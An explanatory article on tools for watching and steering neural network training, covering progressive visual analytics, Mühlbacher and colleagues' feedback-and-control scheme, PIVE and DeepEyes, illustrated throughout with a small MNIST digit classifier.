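# Interactive and progressive visual analysis of neural networks during training

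## What does it mean to watch and steer a neural network while it trains?

Interactive visual analysis of neural networks during training is a set of methods and software for inspecting a network while it is still learning. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the long computation that adjusts them. Most practitioners monitor training through a pair of curves. The systems described here show much more, such as the patterns that parts of the network have learned to detect, and some let a person change the training before it ends. Most of this work belongs to VIS4ML, the field of research on visualizations that help people develop and understand machine learning models.

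### A network with 42,358 weights

The example used throughout is Fidle's *Simple classification with CNN*, a small exercise from a French course on deep learning that trains a network to identify handwritten digits. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The network takes an image and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit.

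The network turns pixels into probabilities through layers, which are successive stages of computation containing adjustable numbers called weights. The first layer has eight filters. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies at many positions of an image, and a network that uses filters this way is called a convolutional network. Each of the eight has nine weights in a three-by-three square, plus a bias, which is one more adjustable number. At each position, the filter multiplies nine neighbouring pixels by its weights, adds up the products and the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. The result is an activation, the number a unit or filter outputs for a given input. Each filter covers 26 by 26 positions, so it turns one image into a map of 676 activations. If its weights match a diagonal stroke, the map has high values wherever the digit has such a stroke.

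The second layer has sixteen filters, which work on the eight maps instead of on pixels. After each of these two layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in every two-by-two block, which leaves 400 numbers after the second. The third layer has 100 units, each of which computes its own weighted sum of all 400 numbers. Counting biases as weights, this layer holds 40,100 of the network's 42,358 weights. Its 100 activations are an embedding of the image, which is the list of numbers a layer uses to represent an input. Images that the network treats alike tend to have similar embeddings. Since nobody can picture 100 dimensions, software usually draws a projection, a two-dimensional map on which similar embeddings tend to lie close together. The last layer converts the 100 activations into the ten probabilities.

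In *Deep Learning with Python*, Watson and Chollet (2025) pass a photograph of a cat through a larger network that distinguishes cats from dogs and plot the activations of every filter. One filter in the first layer appears to detect diagonal edges. The activations in deeper layers contain less information about the particular photograph and more about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Watson and Chollet also warn that the filters a network learns differ from run to run. Anyone comparing two training runs therefore can't assume that the sixth filter of one network corresponds to the sixth filter of the other.

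### One step of training, and 1,888 of them

A training run is one complete execution of the procedure that adjusts a network's weights using data. The weights begin as random numbers, so the digit classifier's ten probabilities begin near 0.1 each. The loss measures how bad the network's predictions are. For a single image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit, and the program averages this over many images. Giving every digit a probability of 0.1 produces a loss of about 2.30, while complete confidence in the right answer produces a loss of zero.

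For each weight, the program then computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient.

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The learning rate, which a person chooses, determines how far the weights move for a given gradient. Training is slow if the rate is too small, but if it is too large, each step overshoots and the loss may fluctuate or grow.

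Kneusel (2022), in *Math for Deep Learning*, applies this rule to a single variable with a fixed learning rate of 0.03. Starting from −0.9, the variable reaches 0.998, effectively the minimum, after 14 steps. The steps get shorter even though the learning rate is fixed, because the slope flattens near the minimum. So a weight that has nearly stopped moving may have reached a minimum, or its gradient may have vanished for a less desirable reason, and the step size alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

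Computing the gradient over all 60,000 images for each step would be slow, so Fidle's program uses mini-batches of 512 images, which makes 118 updates per epoch (one pass through the training data). Any one mini-batch gives a somewhat wrong direction, but MMiDS Textbook's *Neural networks, backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent* explains that the expected direction is still that of steepest descent. The full run of 16 epochs makes 1,888 updates and takes under three minutes. Recording every weight after every update would produce about 80 million numbers.

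Validation data are images that the program never uses for updates, so they show how well the network does on inputs it has not trained on. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights from one moment of a run, often with the state of the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the updates. Many optimisers store information about past gradients. In the cat-and-dog network of *Deep Learning with Python*, the optimiser stores about 3.1 million numbers beside 1.6 million trainable weights, two for every weight. Anyone who wants to return to an earlier moment and continue training as before needs those numbers too. The weights are enough for someone who only wants the best network of the run. Carpentries Incubator's *Training and evaluation*, for example, plots the accuracy curves and then reloads the best weights from disk.

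### What the curves show and what they leave out

Here are some of the figures Fidle printed while the digit classifier trained. Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier gave the correct digit the highest probability.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0987 | 0.2950 | 63.61% | 92.52% |
| 2 | 0.4057 | 0.1628 | 87.29% | 95.48% |
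| 8 | 0.1565 | 0.0613 | 95.34% | 98.18% |
| 13 | 0.1170 | 0.0453 | 96.51% | 98.57% |
| 14 | 0.1135 | 0.0442 | 96.55% | 98.57% |
| 16 | 0.1056 | 0.0395 | 96.87% | 98.74% |

A practitioner can see from this that the network is learning, that most of the gain came in the first two epochs, and that by the end it misreads 126 of the 10,000 validation images. Wang's *Learning Curves* gives the usual diagnosis for runs that go less well. If both losses stay high, the network is underfitting, which means it has not captured the pattern even in its own training data. If the training loss is low but the validation loss is high, the network is overfitting, which means it has fitted peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, validation performance always peaks at some point and then gets worse. The digit classifier's validation loss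 was still falling at epoch 16, where the programmer had decided in advance to stop, so it had not yet reached that peak.

Even these simple numbers need careful reading. Validation accuracy did not change between epochs 13 and 14, although validation loss improved. Hugging Face's course material explains that accuracy changes only when the most probable answer changes, so a network can grow more confident for a while without its accuracy changing. Surprisingly, the network also does better on validation images than on training images in every row. Fidle's program switches off a random share of the activations during training (called dropout, which discourages overfitting) but uses all of them for validation. The training figures also average over the whole epoch, including its weaker beginning.

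A more serious problem is that Fidle's validation images are the MNIST test images, which also supply the final score. This does little harm here, because nobody acted on the validation figures during the run. If somebody had adjusted the settings whenever those figures dipped, the final 98.74% would partly reflect choices made to suit those 10,000 images. Interactive training encourages such adjustments, so showing that a person's interventions improved a network requires test data that the person did not look at.

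In their survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) call loss and accuracy key indicators of progress, but point out that a single number leaves out most of what is interesting about a network's state. Suppose three of the sixteen filters in the second layer give a negative total at every position of every image, so their activations are all zero. The gradient for their weights is also zero, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged unless changes in the first layer make some of those totals positive. The other thirteen filters may work well enough that the accuracy curve looks normal. Similarly, the first layer might settle in epoch 3 while the third keeps changing until the end, and the loss and accuracy curves would only slope gently. DeepEyes, a system from 2017, is designed to find stable layers and useless filters during training.

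When a curve does look wrong, it seldom shows why. In *Overfitting*, a lesson in its machine learning course, Google asks students what to do about an oscillating loss. Google accepts as correct answers removing bad examples from the data, lowering the learning rate, and cutting the training set down to a tiny number of trustworthy examples. These remedies address quite different faults that all produce the same curve.

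Activations can help narrow down possible training problems. In ReLU networks, which set negative totals to zero, activations usually start out diffuse and dense, then become sparser and more localized during training, according to notes from Stanford's CS231n course that xiandong79 reposted in *Cs231n Visualizing Convnets*. A layer that doesn't follow this rule of thumb is worth a closer look, but the departure alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

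### The cost of waiting

There is little need for watching or steering in a three-minute run, because a person can let it finish, inspect the network and start again. But waiting becomes annoying quite soon. A notebook in the University of Washington's *Neural Networks* (2024) trains a network for nearly ten minutes and ends with a warning that the optimisation has not converged. Garcia, Telea and colleagues (2018) report in *A task-and-technique centered survey on visual analytics for deep learning model engineering* that deep networks take days or even weeks to train, often on many graphics processors. A poor choice of settings can mean starting again from scratch. Poor choices are common because small changes in the settings can have large effects that are hard to predict, so much of the design is trial and error. If three filters die on the first day of a two-week run and nobody looks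 until the end, the remaining thirteen days go into training a network with a known type of defect.

Researchers outside deep learning had met the same problem with other slow computations. Visual analytics is analysis that joins computation with interactive pictures, so that a person's judgement can guide it. That only works if the pictures arrive while the person is still thinking about the question. Stolper, Perer and Gotz (2014), in *Progressive Visual Analytics*, named the usual routine "compute-wait-visualize" and proposed an alternative. Progressive visual analytics, in their sense, is visual analytics that shows usable partial results while a long computation is still running. (In the same year Mühlbacher and colleagues published a framework for the kinds of feedback and control that a running computation can offer.)

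Stolper and colleagues' own system searched medical records for frequent sequences of events and did not involve neural networks. The standard algorithm already reported sequences as it found them, but it finished each branch of the search before starting the next, so the early results were not representative of the data. Stolper and colleagues reordered the search to report short, common sequences first. They also let the analyst prioritize promising branches or cut off uninteresting ones. Under their design goals, the display should mark where new results have arrived but redraw only when the analyst asks.

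Stolper and colleagues tried the system for two months with a medical informatician who was studying more than 87,000 surgical patients at a Norwegian hospital. A full search could take up to 30 minutes, and he made many of his findings while only partial results were available. This is encouraging, but it comes from one analyst. They deliberately ran no controlled study and left measuring the advantages and disadvantages to later work.

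Progressive analysis fits training very well in one respect. Stolper and colleagues require partial results to have the same format as the final ones, and a half-trained network meets that requirement exactly because, like the fully trained one, it has 42,358 weights and returns ten probabilities. After one epoch, the digit classifier is already right more than nine times in ten. But once the medical system has found a sequence and counted its patients, that result stands, whereas a filter that looks like an edge detector at epoch 2 may be something else by epoch 10. *Steering the Craft* (Badam, Elmqvist and Fekete, 2017) describes progressive analysis as a way to monitor results, steer the algorithm and decide early when the estimates are convincing. It is much harder to know when to trust an estimate during training.

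Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models*, still suggested applying the approach to training. Most tools at the time examined either the final network or a single snapshot of it, which is not always enough to explain why a training run went badly.

### Looking live, looking back, and stepping in

Discussions of these tools often run together three activities that can occur separately.

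Live analysis means inspecting a network while it trains. According to Hohman and colleagues, many live analysis systems run in a browser window alongside the training program and fetch its latest state. Someone watching the digit classifier this way could notice the three dead filters at the end of epoch 2, about twenty seconds into training.

Analysis of a recorded run uses logs or checkpoints after training has ended. If the program saved a checkpoint after every epoch, the same person could find the same dead filters the next morning, and could also go back to see when they died, which is awkward to do while new results keep arriving. But by then it is too late to change the run. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what to save, and Liu and colleagues list the choice of representative snapshots among the open problems. A recorded run also differs from a finished network, which is only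 the last checkpoint and holds no history.

An intervention is a change that a person or program makes to a network, its data or its training settings because of what was observed. Examples are lowering the learning rate at epoch 3 and removing the dead filters from the design before the next run. The second doesn't require a live view, and live viewing often leads to no intervention. Separating the two helps when judging evidence. If a paper reports that a picture exposed a defect, but the same picture would have exposed it just as well after training ended, the finding supports visualization but not live visualization in particular.

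### Two claims

Advocates of these systems generally claim that watching and intervening help people understand the network and its training. They also claim that doing so produces better networks or improves control of training, for instance by letting people end a hopeless run sooner. Better understanding surely does sometimes lead to these improvements.

Understanding a network does not always lead to a better one. A student may learn from a live display exactly why the three filters died and still end up with a classifier that misreads 126 digits, because the other filters had made up for the loss. Understanding can also come too late to help the run, or concern something that nobody knows how to change.

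Improving training without understanding it is, if anything, more common. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania recommend cutting the learning rate whenever the validation loss stagnates, and call this very effective. A few lines of code can apply that rule without anyone watching the run. Early stopping, which ends a run based on its accuracy on validation data, is just as mechanical. A person can also improve a run without understanding it. Somebody who blames an oscillating loss on bad data, but also lowers the learning rate as a precaution, may fix the run and still be wrong about the cause.

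Whether a live display improves understanding and whether steering improves training have to be tested separately. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask people questions with known answers about a network, and compare those who used the live display with those who had only the training curves or a recording. To test training, they would have to compare steered networks with unsteered ones and with networks controlled by a simple automatic rule, using held-out test data and giving each approach equal computing time.

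## What kinds of feedback and control can a running computation give its user?

A person can watch or steer a training run only if the program gives out information and accepts changes before it finishes. Many programs just take data and settings, run, and return a result or an error. *Opening the Black Box* (Mühlbacher, Piringer and colleagues, 2014) describes what other feedback and control a program could offer, and how visualization developers could get them from existing software without rewriting every algorithm.

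The paper covers algorithms in general, mostly in R, a programming language for statistics. Its running examples are k-means, which sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, and feature selection, which looks for the best subset of variables for a statistical model. Neural networks appear only in a list of algorithms that work in repeated steps, and as one of 14 R implementations in a survey. Applying the scheme to neural network training therefore goes beyond the paper, but the extension is easy.

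Mühlbacher and colleagues note that involving the user can take programming effort, computing time and the user's own effort, and they leave open when it is worthwhile. They cite another group's user study in support of early feedback, but their own measurements cover only speed, not whether involving the user helps. *Human-oriented statistical modeling* (Mühlbacher, 2018), a dissertation that builds on the framework, reports encouraging evaluations with experts from the energy sector. Those experts were choosing decision trees and building regression models, so the results have little bearing on interventions in a running computation.

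### Four types of involvement

The scheme covers the time between the start and end of one computation, and it is based on two distinctions. The first is whether information flows from the computation to the person (feedback) or from the person to the computation (control). The second is whether the information concerns the execution, meaning the run as a process, or the result the run is producing.

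| | Feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Aliveness, absolute progress, relative progress | Cancellation, prioritization |
| Result | Intermediate results, aggregated information, uncertainty, provenance | Inner and outer result control |

Execution feedback helps a person judge whether a result will come and decide whether to do something else in the meantime. A new line of output from the digit classifier confirms that the program is still running. "Update 472" shows absolute progress, and "25% of 1,888 updates" shows relative progress.

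Result feedback is more varied. Some intermediate results, like the half-trained digit classifier, have the same structure as the final result, so the same displays and tests work on both. Loss and accuracy are aggregated information, because each summarizes only one aspect of the network. Provenance records the simplifications behind an intermediate result. If a program saves time by scoring the network on 1,000 of the 10,000 validation images, the display should show this. Uncertainty is the hardest feedback to supply for training. Statisticians can put confidence bounds around a running average from a random sample, but there is no comparably simple bound on how accurate a network will be twelve epochs later.

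A user may cancel a run because the intermediate result is already good enough, or because the final one probably won't be. Prioritization changes the order of the remaining work so that the interesting parts come first. Mühlbacher and colleagues treat it as a borderline case between execution control and result control, since it changes the sequence of intermediate results but not the final one. In gradient descent, however, the order of the mini-batches also affects the final weights, so moving all the sevens in a digit dataset to the front of each epoch would produce a different network. Cancellation differs in training too, because a network stopped before it overfits may be better than the finished one, whereas stopping k-means early gives an approximation to the finished clustering.

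### Changing this run or the next one

Inner result control means changing the state of a computation before it finishes to alter its result. In k-means, a user might shift, merge or split cluster centres between two iterations. With the digit classifier, a user might lower the learning rate after epoch 4 and let the run continue. Outer result control means using the result of one run to set up the next, for example by removing the three dead filters from the design and training again. Any program that finishes allows outer control, so Mühlbacher and colleagues mention it but leave it out of their advice on algorithm design.

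Checkpoints blur this division a little. Suppose somebody reloads the epoch-4 checkpoint the next morning, lowers the learning rate and continues training from there. In outer control, as Mühlbacher and colleagues define it, a new run does not directly reuse earlier results. This run does, so it resembles inner control, even though nobody watched the original run. Saved checkpoints can thus provide much of the control of a live view, but the computing time between when somebody could have stepped in and when they did is lost.

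The argument for result control is that people can contribute their perception and knowledge of the subject, for instance by noticing that k-means is stuck in a poor solution. This is plausible for clusters, since anybody can see when two centres are in the same clump. People can't inspect a network's 42,358 weights this way, so they are more likely to change the learning rate or the data than to edit weights by hand. Mühlbacher and colleagues also warn that result control may make results harder to reproduce. Rerunning the digit classifier from the same initial settings will not produce the same network unless a log records every change the user made and when.

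### Four ways to divide a computation

All four of their technical strategies replace one long computation with smaller steps and let the user look at results or intervene between them. The strategies differ in what the steps are.

Data subsetting runs the whole algorithm on larger and larger parts of the data. A k-means run on a small sample may already show that the analyst chose the wrong number of clusters. The method works with almost any algorithm that takes a table of data, and the developer needs to know very little about the algorithm itself. But every pass starts from scratch. Training the digit classifier on 6,000 images, then 20,000, then all 60,000 means processing 86,000 images per epoch instead of 60,000, or 43% more. Running the passes in parallel saves time but takes more memory. The analyst can step in after each pass, but the passes get longer as the subsets grow, and changing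 a setting usually means restarting the series. Early results are also less informative when the samples don't represent the full data well.

With complexity selection, the algorithm starts with simpler settings or a simpler method. For example, a feature selection program could do a quick greedy search before an exhaustive one. All the extra passes again add to the running time, and a change again usually forces a restart. Progress can be hard to state, because no obvious percentage describes how close a greedy search is to an exhaustive one. The strategy makes sense only if the simple version is a guide to the full one. A digit classifier with four filters trains faster than one with eight, but it might be a poor guide to which filters the larger network will learn.

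In divide and combine, the program splits the work into independent parts and merges their results. For example, it can average a huge table by averaging blocks of rows and weighting each block's average by its size. The program doesn't repeat any full passes, so the extra work is mainly starting each part and merging the results, and the parts can run in parallel. If they are about equal in size, the program can report progress and accept a cancellation at regular intervals. Validation divides well. If the digit classifier gets 2,956 images right in the first three blocks of 1,000, its accuracy so far is 98.5%. If the network changed before the fourth block, the combined accuracy would not describe any single network.

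Dependent subdivision splits an algorithm into steps that each start from the previous step's result, with every intermediate result in the same form as the final one. Mühlbacher and colleagues give k-means, several projection methods and neural network training as examples. The steps repeat no earlier work, so the only overhead comes from pausing. But they cannot run in parallel with one another, because each needs the previous result.

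Mühlbacher and colleagues argue that meaningful inner result control requires this dependence between steps. When a person changes an intermediate result, the next step starts from the changed version, so the change carries forward and earlier work survives. Gradient descent fits this description well. If the weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.48 in the earlier example next has a gradient of 1.5, the old learning rate of 0.01 would move it to 0.465. If the person first cuts the rate to 0.001, the weight moves to 0.4785 instead, and all later steps build on that value.

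An algorithm that runs in suitable steps can still be slow to give its first feedback. t-SNE, a popular projection method, also uses gradient descent, and Mühlbacher and colleagues judged it well suited to user involvement. Pezzotti, Lelieveldt and colleagues objected in *Approximated and User Steerable tSNE for Progressive Visual Analytics* (2015) that t-SNE must first work out which data points are similar, which can take minutes or hours and produces nothing worth showing. Their version starts with approximate similarities and refines them while the user is already looking at the map. (Pezzotti was later the first author of DeepEyes.) Training a network doesn't have this problem because it starts from random weights.

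### How often to pause

Mühlbacher and colleagues call the amount of work between two pauses the step size, *s*. A small step size gives the user frequent feedback and chances to act, but pauses take up more of the run.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A run consists of 10,000 training steps of 0.1 seconds each. Each pause takes 0.5 seconds, in which the program copies out activations, redraws the display and checks for commands. Then

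total time = 10,000 × 0.1 + (10,000 / *s*) × 0.5 seconds

and one full cycle of computing and pausing takes 0.1 × *s* + 0.5 seconds.

| Steps between pauses | Pauses | Time spent pausing | Total time | One full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 s | 1,500 s | 1.5 s |
| 100 | 100 | 50 s | 1,050 s | 10.5 s |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 s | 1,005 s | 100.5 s |

A fault that begins just after a pause isn't visible until the next one, a full cycle later. Suppose the person then takes 20 seconds to recognize it and choose a remedy, but just misses a pause, so the command waits another full cycle. In this worst case the fault lasts 23 seconds with a pause every 10 steps, 41 seconds with one every 100, and 221 seconds with one every 1,000. Pausing every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 adds 45 seconds to the run and can save 180 seconds of wasted training on a single fault. Pausing every 10 steps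 adds another 450 seconds and saves at most 18 more per fault, so it would take at least 25 faults to recover that time. Very frequent updates soon stop being worthwhile because they don't shorten the 20 seconds the person needs.

Updates also need to come at a pace people can comfortably follow. Fekete and Primet (2016), in *Progressive Analytics*, cite the usual figures: a response within 0.1 seconds feels instant, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention wanders. By that standard, a pause every 100 steps is about right here. But these figures apply to someone waiting for an answer. For someone who checks a two-week run twice a day, an update every few minutes would probably be enough.

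Another drawback of counting steps, Fekete and Primet point out, is that it doesn't limit how long an iteration takes. In *Opening the Black Box*, two iterations of k-means took 0.1 seconds on 20,000 rows and 19.7 seconds on two million. Fekete and Primet's toolkit, ProgressiVis, therefore gives each component a fixed amount of time, one second by default, and estimates from recent speed how many steps will fit.

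### Who runs the loop

In client-driven integration, the visualization tool starts each step, pauses the computation, and passes information back and forth. It calls the algorithm for, say, 100 updates, displays the resulting network, and calls again. This can work even if the algorithm's programmer never thought about visualization. For dependent subdivision, though, the tool must be able to specify exactly how much work to do, and to extract and restore the full state. In training, that state includes the optimiser's stored numbers as well as the weights.

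In algorithm-driven integration, the pauses are part of the algorithm's code. The programmer can put them where they add little computing time, do the setup only once, and check for a stop command much more often than the program sends results. In the invented example, copying and drawing probably take up most of the half-second, so the program could check for commands at every step but redraw only every 1,000 steps. Mühlbacher and colleagues advise algorithm developers to let users set the rates of feedback and control, and to provide callbacks. A callback is a function that somebody else writes and the algorithm runs at set points, such as after each iteration. The Interactive Training software uses callbacks to interact with a training run.

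Mühlbacher and colleagues examined 14 common algorithms in R to find out how much of this was already possible. All 14 met the requirements of at least one client-driven strategy, and 12 took data tables, which made data subsetting structurally possible. The gaps were often small. The function for support vector machines, another kind of trainable classifier, learns in iterations, but callers could not run a few iterations and then resume. One clustering function accepted starting points from the user but could not run its iterations in separate calls.

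Built-in support was much rarer. Six algorithms, including the neural network package, printed their progress as text, which is awkward for another program to read. Only the t-SNE package accepted a callback. None of the 14 responded to control signals while running, possibly because people usually ran R from a single-threaded command line. Feedback was therefore more common than control in this survey, but it covered only R in 2014 and can't be used to judge current deep learning libraries.

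Where the two programs run also affects how quickly they can exchange data. Mühlbacher and colleagues moved a gigabyte of numbers from their visualization tool to R in 0.17 seconds when both shared one process, and in 8.5 seconds when R ran on another computer in the local network. Sending a few cluster centres takes little time in either setup, but sending every activation of a large network after every training step would be slow.

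Developers still build controls from scratch for each system. In *ProGram*, Jung and Jo (2026) reviewed 18 progressive systems and found that ten let users pause and resume, each through its own custom code. DeepEyes is among the eight that do not. Jung and Jo propose a shared language for describing such computations. Its design is client-driven, and each chunk of work is either a batch of records or a limited number of iterations. The requirements for these systems have changed less. In *ProVega*, Filosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2026) base another such language on 64 requirements from the literature, including aliveness, progress, cancellation and prioritization from Mühlbacher and colleagues.

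### Showing every iteration

*PIVE* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2017) shows the result of every iteration, the smallest step size available. To limit the slowdown, it computes in one thread and draws in another, so the algorithm doesn't have to stop while the display updates.

The case for this design is that iterative methods tend to improve most early on, and that people don't need a precise answer to read a plot. When Kim and colleagues projected 500 handwritten digits with multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between data points, the map was stable within 20 of its 93 iterations. A t-SNE map of 1,558 spoken letters was stable by about iteration 130 of 1,000. But with latent Dirichlet allocation, which sorts documents into topics, many documents were still changing topics after 1,200 iterations. PIVE therefore charts how much the result changes from one iteration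 to the next, to help users judge when to start relying on it.

PIVE offers two forms of inner result control. In a soft replacement, the user changes part of the intermediate result and the algorithm keeps adjusting it. In a hard replacement, the changed part stays fixed while everything else adapts to it. Freezing one layer of a neural network while the others train would be similar. Kim and colleagues used hard replacement to freeze three clear clusters at the sixth iteration of a k-means run, which fixed 32% of the documents. The remaining iterations ran much faster, and fewer than 10% of the documents ended up in a different cluster than they would have without the intervention. In the topic example, the researchers removed unclear documents at around iteration 300 and had better topics by around iteration 700, whereas the usual routine would have taken two full runs of 1,000 iterations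 each. Both are demonstrations by the system's own developers, with no comparison group of users.

The argument about precision is weaker for training. People only look at a map, so one that is nearly right serves about as well as a finished one, but a trained network has to perform a task. The digit classifier misclassified 748 validation images after its first epoch and 126 after its last. Early results may be enough to diagnose a network long before it is good enough to use. Kim and colleagues suggest that deep networks could benefit from PIVE, for example if people corrected misclassified items during training, but they did not try it.

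## How does DeepEyes show what each layer is learning, and what did its authors change?

DeepEyes is a program that shows what each layer of a neural network responds to while the network is still training. Its purpose is to help people choose a network's design, meaning how many layers it has and how many filters go in each. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018), in *DeepEyes*, concluded, after talking to the machine learning experts who helped to develop the system, that existing tools gave designers little help in improving a network. (The paper appeared online in 2017.) They set out five tasks that a designer should be able to do during training:

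1. Find the layers that have become stable, because these are ready for a closer look while the rest of the network keeps changing.
2. Find degenerated filters, which contribute nothing to the solution.
3. Find patterns in the data that no filter detects, which may mean that the network needs more filters or layers.
4. Find oversized layers, which have more filters than they use.
5. Decide whether the network has a layer too many or too few.

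All of these concern the design. Somebody who suspects a bad learning rate would get only indirect help.

The main example is a digit network that comes with Caffe, a deep learning library. It uses the same MNIST images as the digit classifier but has about ten times as many weights. It has two convolutional layers, Conv1 with 20 filters and Conv2 with 50, followed by FC1, a fully connected layer of 500 units, and FC2, which has ten units that each output the score for one digit. Pezzotti and colleagues also call the units of a fully connected layer "filters".

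### Image patches instead of weights

A convolutional filter produces hundreds of activations for each image, one per position, so no single number describes its response to an image. DeepEyes therefore works with patches, where a patch is the part of an image that can affect a filter's activation at one position. Patches for Conv1 are 5 by 5 pixels. Patches for Conv2 are larger, at 14 by 14 pixels, because Conv2 works on the pooled output of Conv1. For FC1 and FC2, the patch is the whole image.

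For every mini-batch, DeepEyes picks random patches for each layer and records how strongly each of the layer's filters responds to them. By default, it takes enough patches to cover at least half of each image. Half an MNIST image is 392 pixels and a Conv1 patch has 25, so DeepEyes needs at least 16 patches per image, or 1,024 for a mini-batch of 64. It may need more because random patches can overlap, but the total is still a small fraction of the 36,864 positions where Conv1 applies its filters in the same mini-batch.

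The network already computes these activations to update its weights, and they are easy to access. For example, a short loop in Caffe's introductory notebook runs one update at a time and reads out losses and scores in between. DeepEyes trains its networks through Caffe and refreshes its overview after every update, so in Mühlbacher and colleagues' terms it appears to be a client-driven system with a step size of one.

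DeepEyes uses patches because people can recognize a piece of an image but learn little from a table of weights. The approach also works for convolutional layers, which earlier maps of this kind could not handle because they needed each filter to take the complete image as input.

### Measuring how selective a layer is

A person can't watch hundreds of filters in every layer at once, so DeepEyes starts with one small chart per layer. This chart, the Perplexity Histogram, shows whether the layer is still changing.

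For each patch, DeepEyes divides every filter's activation by the total for the layer, so that each filter gets a share and the shares add up to one. It then computes the perplexity of those shares, a measure from information theory. With *n* filters and shares *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the standard formula is

perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* log₂ *pₙ*)

Suppose a layer has four filters and their shares for some patch are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first filter contributes 0.360 to *H* and each of the others contributes 0.332, so *H* is 1.357. The perplexity is 2^1.357, or about 2.56, so the response is about as spread out as if two and a half filters had responded equally. The perplexity would be 1 if only one filter responded and 4 if all four responded equally.

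Pezzotti and colleagues treat each layer as a classifier for patterns not named in advance. A patch has low perplexity when a few filters respond to it and the others hardly do, which they take as a sign that the layer has detected a pattern. A histogram sorts the sampled patches into 30 bins by perplexity, which ranges from 1 to the number of filters. A second histogram shows recent changes, with green bars for bins that gained patches and red bars for bins that lost them. When patches move left, toward lower perplexity, the layer is becoming more selective.

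In the Caffe digit network, Conv1's histogram was moving left after 10 updates while Conv2's was moving right. Pezzotti and colleagues attribute Conv2's shift to the changes in Conv1, whose output it depends on. After 80 updates, Conv2 had become more selective, but Conv1 was still unstable. By update 300, Conv1's histogram had stopped moving and Conv2's was shifting only slightly, so they considered both layers ready for inspection. At 64 images per update, update 300 comes less than a third of the way through the first epoch.

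The loss and accuracy curves can't show one layer adjusting to another like this. But low perplexity doesn't always mean that a layer is good at detecting patterns. Suppose one filter responds strongly to every patch and takes a share of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the other three. The perplexity is about 1.18 for every patch, so the histogram looks excellent, even though that filter's response doesn't distinguish one patch from another.

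The formula also assumes that no activation is negative. In Caffe's layer definitions for this network, the only ReLU (the step that sets negative totals to zero) comes after FC1, as Debian's *lenet.prototxt* shows. So Conv1 and Conv2 can output negative numbers, and a negative share has no logarithm. Pezzotti and colleagues don't explain whether DeepEyes ignores negative activations or uses their absolute values.

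### Does an unchanging histogram prove that a layer has settled?

Pezzotti and colleagues treat a stable histogram as a sign that the layer has learned what it could, although the histogram can stay the same while the layer's filters change.

Suppose that in a layer of four filters, the first has a share of 0.7 for vertical strokes and the second has 0.7 for horizontal ones, with 0.1 for every other filter. If the two filters exchange roles, both kinds of patch still have a perplexity of 2.56, so the histogram is the same even though every later layer has to adapt to the swap. The exchange would normally take many updates, because gradient descent moves the weights in small steps. Halfway through, the shares might be 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 3.30, so the histogram might change for a while and then return. Even that change may not be visible, because the histogram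 only shows how many patches are in each bin, and its bars stay the same if as many patches enter each bin as leave it.

Dividing by the total also discards the strength of the response. Activations of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give the same perplexity as activations of 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so a layer's output could fall to a hundredth of its former level without changing its histogram. The problem is worse for blank background patches, whose pixels are all zero. Each Conv1 filter then outputs only its bias, so the shares reflect a few small numbers unrelated to any pattern.

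The bins are also coarse for wide layers. FC1 has 500 filters, so each of its 30 bins is about 17 units wide, and a patch whose perplexity fell from 30 to 20 would stay in the same bin. Finally, a layer may show no change because something prevents it from learning, such as a tiny learning rate or a zero gradient.

If a layer's histogram moves by more than the random choice of patches would explain, the layer is changing, but a still histogram doesn't mean the layer has settled. DeepEyes uses the histograms to choose where to look next, and they are good enough for that. Anyone who wants to freeze or shrink a layer based on its histogram should check further, for example by running the same patches through two checkpoints and comparing each filter's activations.

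### Dead filters and filters that respond to everything

Once a layer looks stable, the user opens its Activation Heatmap, a grid with one coloured cell per filter. The colour shows either the filter's maximum activation, which is its strongest response to any sampled patch, or its frequency of activation, which is the share of sampled patches on which it was active. By default, a filter counts as active when its response exceeds half of the highest activation in the layer.

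The two measures identify opposite faults. A dead filter never responds, so its maximum is close to zero, while a filter that responds strongly to every patch has a frequency close to one. Neither helps the network distinguish between inputs. The frequency view would reveal the problem with the filter that had a share of 0.97 and made the histogram look so good.

Because the weights keep changing, a recorded maximum can be out of date. A filter may respond strongly at update 20 and not at all by update 60. DeepEyes therefore tracks when each filter last reached 80% of its own maximum and shrinks the filter's cell as more time passes. The user can also reset the maximum. Large layers fit on the display too, since 4,096 filters with cells of 5 by 5 pixels take up a square of 320 by 320 pixels.

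After 100 updates of the Caffe digit network, 10 of Conv1's 20 filters had very low maximum activations, and several others were active on every patch. Pezzotti and colleagues concluded that the layer was oversized. This was surprisingly early to judge, because their histograms show that Conv1 was still unstable at update 80, and the next one they include is from update 300. Shrinking cells show which filters used to be active, but the display can't identify weak filters that will become useful later.

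Wasted filters occur in ordinary training. *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) reports that four of the 32 first-layer filters in a standard network for small colour photographs consisted entirely of zeros. Such filters are safe to remove, but filters with small weights may not be. *Towards Compact ConvNets via Structure-Sparsity Regularized Filter Pruning* (2019) warns that they can still affect the loss a great deal, because later layers transform their output in nonlinear ways. The same caution applies to small activations.

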